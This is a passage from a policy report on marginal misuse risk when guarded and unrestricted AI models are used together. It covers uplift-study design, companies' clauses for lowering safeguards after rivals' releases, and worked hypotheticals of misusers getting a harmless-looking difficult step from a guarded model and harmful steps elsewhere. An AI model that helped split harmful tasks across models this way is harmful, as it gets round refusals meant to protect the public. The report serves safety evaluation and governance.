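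Vaccaro and colleagues give a fivefold increase as an example of the smallest effect worth detecting. Starting from a 6.6% success rate, a study with 95% power would need only about 53 people per group to detect that increase, and Hong and colleagues' trial was large enough. But with a fivefold threshold, a model that triples success would go unnoticed.

The proposal's advice on negative results is more useful. A study that finds no significant difference hasn't shown that a model is safe, and researchers who want to claim safety should test whether the effect is smaller than a limit they chose in advance. For example, if a model has no effect and the success rate is 6.6%, a study needs about 175 people per group to have an 80% chance of showing that the model doesn't double the rate. The laboratory trial had fewer than half as many.

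Vaccaro and colleagues also want researchers to show that proxy tasks predict the real ones. They would describe each task by features such as complexity, required expertise and domain, calculate how similar two tasks are, and check that uplift on one predicts uplift on the other. In their appendix, they accept a correlation of 0.25, but a proxy with that correlation explains only about 6% of the variation in the result, which is a weak basis for deciding that a model is safe.

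### Results that age before publication

The laboratory trial ended in August 2025, and the paper appeared in February 2026. By October 2026 the models in it were more than a year old. The AI group also got new models during the trial, GPT-5 on 7 August and Claude Opus 4.1 on 18 August, so it didn't have the same tools throughout. The written study had the same problem when Claude Opus 4 came out halfway through, although only 11% of participants used it.

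Fixing the model versions at the start makes the result easier to interpret, but people may have stopped using those models by the time it is published. Adding each new release keeps the study closer to real use but makes it less clear what was measured. For a four-group study, fixing the versions is the better choice, because a change to either model could alter the interaction between them and researchers could not tell which change was responsible.

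Vaccaro and colleagues suggest forecasting uplift between trials. Researchers would use past studies to learn how benchmark scores relate to uplift, predict a new model's uplift from its scores, and run a new trial only when the prediction crosses a threshold. There isn't yet enough data for this, since only five of the nine evaluations in their table report an uplift ratio, and they use different tasks. Benchmark scores may also predict uplift poorly. The models in the laboratory trial had done very well on biology benchmarks but barely helped novices finish.

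An open-weight model's files don't change, so researchers can also save the copy they used in one study and give it to a new group years later. If the new group does better than the first, people have become more skilled at using AI or the recruits are different, and the researchers can allow for this when they compare a new guarded model with the old model.

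## Using the result in a release decision

Once a developer knows how much misuse risk its model adds when people already have other models, it must decide whether to release the model and with which safeguards. Large developers make these decisions under published safety frameworks that set out which dangerous abilities call for which protections. Several frameworks also let a developer take rivals' models into account, and some let it weaken its safeguards because a rival has released a similar model with weaker ones. Whether weakening safeguards is safe in that case depends partly on what the two models can do together.

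### What six companies wrote

Williams and colleagues at the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), a London non-profit, collected the relevant passages in October 2025. The table gives the key words of each passage and any changes since. The entries for the last four companies rely on *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, a December 2025 comparison of twelve frameworks by METR, an organisation that tests AI models. Those companies may have issued new versions in 2026.

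| Company | Wording in October 2025 | Since then |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | May adjust safeguards if this "does not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm" | Apparently unchanged |
| Anthropic | Might lower safeguards because its own added risk "would be small" | Replaced in February 2026 |
| Google DeepMind | May adjust security if a model isn't "meaningfully different from other publicly available models" with weaker security | Same version in December 2025 |
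| Meta | Critical threshold applies if the threat "would not occur without this particular model" | Same framework in December 2025 |
| Microsoft | Counts uplift "over and above currently available tools and information", including open-weight models | Same framework in December 2025 |
| Amazon | Counts uplift "in excess of other publicly available research or existing tools" | Same framework in December 2025 |

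These passages work in two ways. OpenAI and Anthropic wrote exceptions that let a company reduce safeguards because of a rival, even after concluding that its model needs them. Meta, Microsoft and possibly Amazon put the comparison with rivals into the threshold itself, so a rival's release can mean that the safeguards are never required. This is harder for outsiders to notice because the company has no change to announce. Google DeepMind is closer to the first group, because its threshold for biological and similar weapons uses a baseline without generative AI and it considers rivals only when choosing its protections.

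OpenAI's clause, in the April 2025 version of its Preparedness Framework, is the most detailed. It applies when a rival releases a model with High or Critical capability without comparable safeguards. A model with High capability could significantly worsen existing routes to severe harm, and one with Critical capability could open new ones. Before lowering its own safeguards, OpenAI says it would rigorously confirm that such a release had happened and judge that the change wouldn't meaningfully increase overall risk. It would also announce the change, keep its safeguards more protective than the rival's and share information to support that claim. Fortune (2025) reported that critics objected to the clause when OpenAI published it.

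The clause still seems to be in force. OpenAI announced in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (18 August 2026) that it would revise the framework. On 1 September, its *Path to Astra* still applied the existing Critical threshold to its new model. In November, its *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) described safety cases, which are structured arguments that a model is safe enough, and a safety review before each stage of development. OpenAI does not appear to have replaced the clause since.

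OpenAI may have less room to use the clause than the wording suggests. Its *Frontier Governance Framework*, published in May 2026 to meet Californian and EU law, commits it not to deploy a model whose remaining risk is unacceptable unless further safeguards reduce that risk. The commitment has no exception for rivals' releases, and California requires large developers to comply with the frameworks they publish. But OpenAI decides how much risk is acceptable, so it could still take rivals into account when making that decision.

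### Anthropic's change of direction

Anthropic's 2023 policy allowed the company to loosen its restrictions only in an extreme emergency caused by a reckless rival. In October 2024 it widened the exception to cover any developer that passed, or was about to pass, one of Anthropic's thresholds without equivalent safeguards. If it used the exception, Anthropic promised to acknowledge the overall risk and press the US government to act.

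The February 2026 version reversed this. Williams and Freund explain in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* that Anthropic used to start from a high level of safeguards and could lower them if rivals did less. It now starts from a lower level and promises stronger measures if other companies adopt them or if it has a clear lead. It also promises a significant effort to match a rival's safeguards when they are more effective and cost about the same. Anthropic also dropped its implied promise to pause development if it couldn't keep risk acceptable.

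The version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) in force since 8 July 2026 still separates the measures the company plans to take whatever others do from the industry-wide recommendations it won't follow alone. The first group includes maintaining its current protections against chemical and biological misuse, so a rival's careless release should no longer lead Anthropic to lower them.

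One of the industry recommendations suits pair tests well. Anthropic asks developers to make a strong argument that using their products will not make people significantly more likely to cause catastrophic harm. That argument would have to cover a person who gets a difficult but harmless step from Claude and the rest from an unrestricted model, since using Claude is part of why they are more likely to succeed. However, the February version also removed references to hacking, where the original pair tests found some of their largest gains.

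### Why a company would want such a clause

Companies use the argument for moving baselines to make a case about safeguards too. If a rival's model already helps everyone who might misuse it, a second company's strict filters stop almost no one but still block some students, doctors and security staff by mistake. The money and staff time spent on the filters could go to more effective safeguards.

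Anthropic also argues that if careful developers pause while others continue, the developers with the weakest protections will set the pace, and the careful ones will lose the ability to do safety research on leading models. Williams and Freund largely accept that this problem is real and see a benefit in admitting it. Under the old policy, declaring that a model had crossed a threshold could trigger very expensive measures, so Anthropic had a reason not to declare it. Keeping the old exception would also have tempted the company to argue that its added risk was small when it wasn't.

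There are precedents for comparing risks in this way. If several laboratories already study a virus, regulators may consider the risk added by another laboratory fairly low. European transport regulators use a principle called GAMAB, after its French initials, which requires that a new system be no more dangerous than the best existing ones. But neither precedent involves lowering a standard because somebody else has broken it. Williams and colleagues remark that an airline could hardly persuade a regulator to accept weaker safety measures because a competitor had killed more passengers.

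The companies' argument also applies mainly to deliberate misuse. If one company's chatbot sometimes encourages suicidal users, a second company that drops its precautions against this still exposes more people to the same danger.

### Three things the company has to establish

Williams and colleagues divide the companies' claim into three steps, each of which can go wrong.

1. The rival's model has crossed the capability threshold. In May 2025 Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 with stronger protections because it could not yet tell whether the model had crossed its own threshold. A company judging someone else's model usually has less to go on, and published scores may exaggerate what the model can do. Overestimating the rival would lead the company to lower its safeguards without good reason.

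2. The rival's safeguards are weaker. Even safeguards that a rival doesn't keep secret can be hard to compare, because quite different methods can protect equally well. Williams and colleagues add that companies seem to lack rigorous ways of measuring even their own safeguards. Underestimating the rival's would have the same effect as overestimating its capability.

3. Lowering one's own safeguards wouldn't meaningfully increase total risk. Neither OpenAI nor Anthropic defined how large an increase would count as meaningful, or as more than small.

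The first two steps are much easier when the rival's model is open-weight, since the company can download and test it. Companies can also test each other's closed models, as OpenAI and Anthropic did in 2025. The chance of error grows with each step. If a company is 80% sure of each step and the errors are independent, it is only about 51% sure of all three.

For the third step, as in studies with people, the company has to test whether the increase is below a limit chosen in advance. Suppose people using everything now available complete 40% of the test tasks, and lowering the safeguards would not change that rate. The company would then need about 1,200 independent tasks under each condition to have an 80% chance of showing that the increase is below 5 percentage points, with a one-sided test at the 5% level. A limit of 10 points would require about 300, the number in the vulnerable-code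 test. Using the same tasks under both conditions would reduce these figures, but a company that wants to rely on the clause should still expect to run a larger test than most published so far.

### Knowing about the rival and being able to switch

The third step also depends on Williams and colleagues' three conditions, which are that users know about the rival's model, can switch to it easily and gain nothing from using both models. The first two can fail. Someone planning an attack might use the most famous chatbot without realising that a less famous one would help more. Switching is usually easy, but moving from a closed service to an open-weight model can require hardware and skill.

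In a hypothetical example, a rival's unrestricted model completes 70% of a set of harmful tasks. The company's model completes 2% with its safeguards and would complete 65% without them. People who use both models complete 71% of the tasks now and would complete 73% if the company dropped its safeguards, so the measured increase is only 2 points.

Suppose that 40 of 100 misusers know about the rival's model and can run it, while the other 60 have only the company's. With the safeguards in place, about 30 of the 100 succeed (28 of the 40 and 1 of the 60). Without them, about 68 do. Dropping the safeguards more than doubles the successes, even though it makes almost no difference to people who already use both models. A pair test can't reveal this because it assumes everyone has both. The company therefore needs to estimate how many misusers have both models. The records of accounts that companies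 have closed for misuse are one of the few available sources for that estimate.

### What pair results say about the third condition

Whether misusers gain from using both models depends on what the rival is good at. Here are three hypothetical unrestricted rivals to the same company's model. Rival A is the one from the example above. Rivals B and C are both weak at the one difficult step, which looks harmless, but C is better than B at the openly harmful steps.

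| | Rival A | Rival B | Rival C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rival's model alone | 70% | 8% | 8% |
| With the company's model, safeguards on | 71% | 40% | 61% |
| With the company's model, safeguards lowered | 73% | 65% | 65% |
| Increase from lowering the safeguards | 2 points | 25 points | 4 points |
| What the company's model adds now | 1 point | 32 points | 53 points |

The companies' argument holds for A, at least for people who know about A and can use it, but it fails for B because lowering the safeguards would add 25 points.

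With rival C, lowering the safeguards would add only 4 points, because the refusals have already stopped working against people who have C. This is the most misleading case, since a company could argue that such a small increase isn't meaningful. People who have C succeed 61% of the time when the company's model supplies the difficult step, and would succeed 8% of the time without it. Before C came out, the company's model added only 2 points, since it refused the harmful steps and nothing else would do them. The rival's release is therefore a reason to strengthen protection of the difficult step. To tell C from A, a company has to report the score for the rival on its own as well as the effect of lowering its own safeguards.

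The evidence doesn't yet show how common each case is. Jones and colleagues paired strong guarded models with much weaker ones, while the clauses concern rivals of similar capability. If a rival matched the company's model at every step, combining the two would add nothing. But two models can both count as High without being equally good at each step, and Kimi K3, which does well on general benchmarks, was far behind the leading US models at hacking. Jones and colleagues also found pairs that gained nothing, so a company shouldn't assume that a pair will gain or that it won't. The existence of an unrestricted rival isn't enough to justify weaker safeguards, and the company has to test the two models together on each kind of task for which it wants to weaken them.

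### How standards slip

OpenAI's promise to stay more protective than the rival only partly prevents a race to the bottom. Suppose the least careful company blocks 20% of harmful requests and OpenAI drops from 90% to 25%. OpenAI has kept its promise, and a company whose policy requires only equivalent protection can now drop to 20%. If the least careful company later drops to 5%, the others can follow again.

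OpenAI's clause also includes no rule for when the company would restore its safeguards if the rival strengthened its own. Without such a rule, one developer's temporary lapse could permanently weaken other developers' safeguards. A company that keeps the exception could set an expiry date for each use and justify any renewal with new tests.

Small reductions can also add up unnoticed, like the ten small releases described earlier. Anthropic's new promise to match stronger safeguards works in the opposite direction, but only when Anthropic judges the cost to be comparable.

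Lowering safeguards may harm the company too. Williams and colleagues mention lost public trust, and point out that a reputation for safety can attract customers and staff. They also think a company might be in a weaker legal position if it had recognised a risk, protected against it and then stopped, because it could no longer claim that the harm was unforeseeable.

### Who answers for joint harm

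Courts often use the "but-for" test, which asks whether the harm would have happened without the defendant's conduct. Each of the five asbestos mines in the earlier example would escape blame under this test. To avoid results like this, some legal systems drop the test when several parties contribute to one harm.

Misuse of combined models can have the same structure. Suppose five guarded models all do the difficult step equally well. A misuser succeeds 40% of the time with an unrestricted model and any one of the five, and 8% of the time with the unrestricted model alone. If one of the five developers restricts the step, success stays at 40% because the misuser can switch to another guarded model. If all five restrict it, success falls to 8%. Each developer can truthfully say that its own model makes no difference, though together the five raise success by 32 percentage points. Meta's threshold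 has the same weakness, because a threat that would remain after removing any single model doesn't count against any of them.

The but-for test gives a different result when only one guarded model can do the step. Llama 2 70B and Claude 3 Opus did far better together on the vulnerable-code test than either did alone, so under the but-for test each is responsible for nearly the whole outcome. The but-for test can therefore find that no model is responsible or that every model is fully responsible, depending on whether the models can replace each other.

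The analogy is limited because the mines exposed the worker directly, whereas here a third person deliberately causes the harm, and the guarded model's developer may have supplied only an ordinary answer. Some courts might treat the misuser's act as the only cause that matters. Williams and colleagues say a full legal analysis is beyond their scope. Their clearest example is of several models contributing to nonconsensual sexual images of one person.

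For a release decision, it is more useful to ask what each developer could still change. The developer of a closed model can restrict its model's help with the difficult step at any time. The developer of an open-weight model can act only before release, so it has a stronger duty to test beforehand how much misuse risk its model would add in combination with the safeguarded models already in use.

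### The EU Code of Practice

The EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice sets out how developers can meet their duties under the AI Act. According to Williams and colleagues, it seems to allow comparisons with open models in decisions about security, meaning protection of a model's weights from theft. This makes sense when an open model is better at everything than the developer's model, since a thief would gain nothing. But a developer's model that is weaker overall might still be better at one step, and then a stolen copy could add risk when combined with other models.

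Williams and colleagues find it less clear whether developers may use rivals as the baseline for safety measures such as refusals and filters. A company that relied on a rival's release to justify weakening its filters in the EU would therefore take a legal risk.

Under the Code's rule on risk tiers, which METR quotes, signatories must define measurable tiers in terms of the model's capabilities, including at least one that the model hasn't reached. They may also use risk estimates and other suitable metrics. A signatory could therefore define a tier by the model's score when used with a named unrestricted partner model, but the rule doesn't require it to consider models used together. California's law similarly requires large developers to set thresholds for whether "a frontier model" has capabilities that could pose a catastrophic risk.

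### Five responses and what they cost legitimate users

The pair result shows which responses are worthwhile. With a rival like A, restricting the company's own model would prevent very little, and the company's main task is to disclose the high total risk. With a rival like C, restricting one step could prevent most of the successes.

**Reporting total and marginal risk.** Under its February 2026 policy, Anthropic publishes a Risk Report every three to six months that covers total and marginal risk and gives its reasons for going ahead. If a decision rests partly on marginal risk, Anthropic's board and its Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate oversight body, must approve the report. Williams and Freund welcome this but note that the company still largely assesses itself. Reports place almost no burden on legitimate users, but they could help misusers if they named the most effective pairs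 of models, since many misusers may not know which unrestricted model to choose. Developers can publish the list of baseline models and the overall scores, and share the ranking of pairs only with other developers and government testers.

**Retesting after release.** In its Frontier Governance Framework, OpenAI commits to recording the foreseeable conditions under which its reasons for accepting a model's risk might no longer hold. One specific condition could be the release of any unrestricted model that raises the pair's score above 20%. If a developer restricts its model after retesting, a laboratory or software company that built on it could lose a function halfway through a project, so developers should give notice where the danger allows it. Developers can't recall an open-weight model, but retesting it can still warn others.

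**Restricting sensitive but harmless capabilities.** Of the five options, only this one directly reduces what a combination can do, but it also burdens legitimate users the most. Suppose 20,000 people a year ask a model for the difficult step and ten of them intend harm. A complete block turns away 19,990 legitimate users to stop those ten. If the developer instead verifies users, and 95% of the legitimate ones pass, about 1,000 still lose access. These are likely to include students, independent researchers and people whose employers the developer can't easily check. Anthropic already exempts some trusted users from its filters. The Hugging Face break-in, where safeguards hindered investigators, suggests that developers should also approve emergency users in advance. The restriction also fails if another guarded model still provides the step, as with the five developers above.

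Each developer can run a helpful-only version of its own model, which outsiders usually can't. If developers used the same tasks and graders and shared the results, they could see which of their models supply the same difficult step and restrict it together. Sharing results has little effect on users, but under joint restrictions a legitimate user whom one company refuses can no longer go to another. Companies could also use such agreements to limit competition under the cover of safety, so an outside body should be able to review them. Shared tasks may leak into training data, and some open-weight developers may not take part.

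A public body could assess models from different companies together. AISI and CAISI have already run the same hacking tests on Kimi K3 and on US models with their safeguards off. If they tested the US models with safeguards on and added a run that combined them with Kimi K3, they would have most of a pair test. A public body could also compare reports from several companies to spot one person using different models for different parts of a task.

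The companies say they want something of this kind. Anthropic writes that third parties should decide which developers must argue for their models' safety and whether the arguments are good enough, while sparing smaller developers unnecessary work. Business Today's *OpenAI warns of autonomous AI risks, urges to set global rules* reports that OpenAI called for international standards covering open and closed models in September 2026. OpenAI later proposed common thresholds so that cautious developers aren't at a disadvantage, according to People Matters' *OpenAI proposes limits on superintelligence to preserve human control*. That proposal concerns AI that surpasses human abilities, not the combined misuse of existing models, but it addresses the same competitive pressure.

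A public body could delay releases and reduce privacy for legitimate users. Testing every important pair before release takes weeks, and investigators who want to follow one person across several companies need records of what people asked. The body could limit both effects by testing only the pairs that a new model is likely to change, and by asking companies only for information about accounts they have already flagged.
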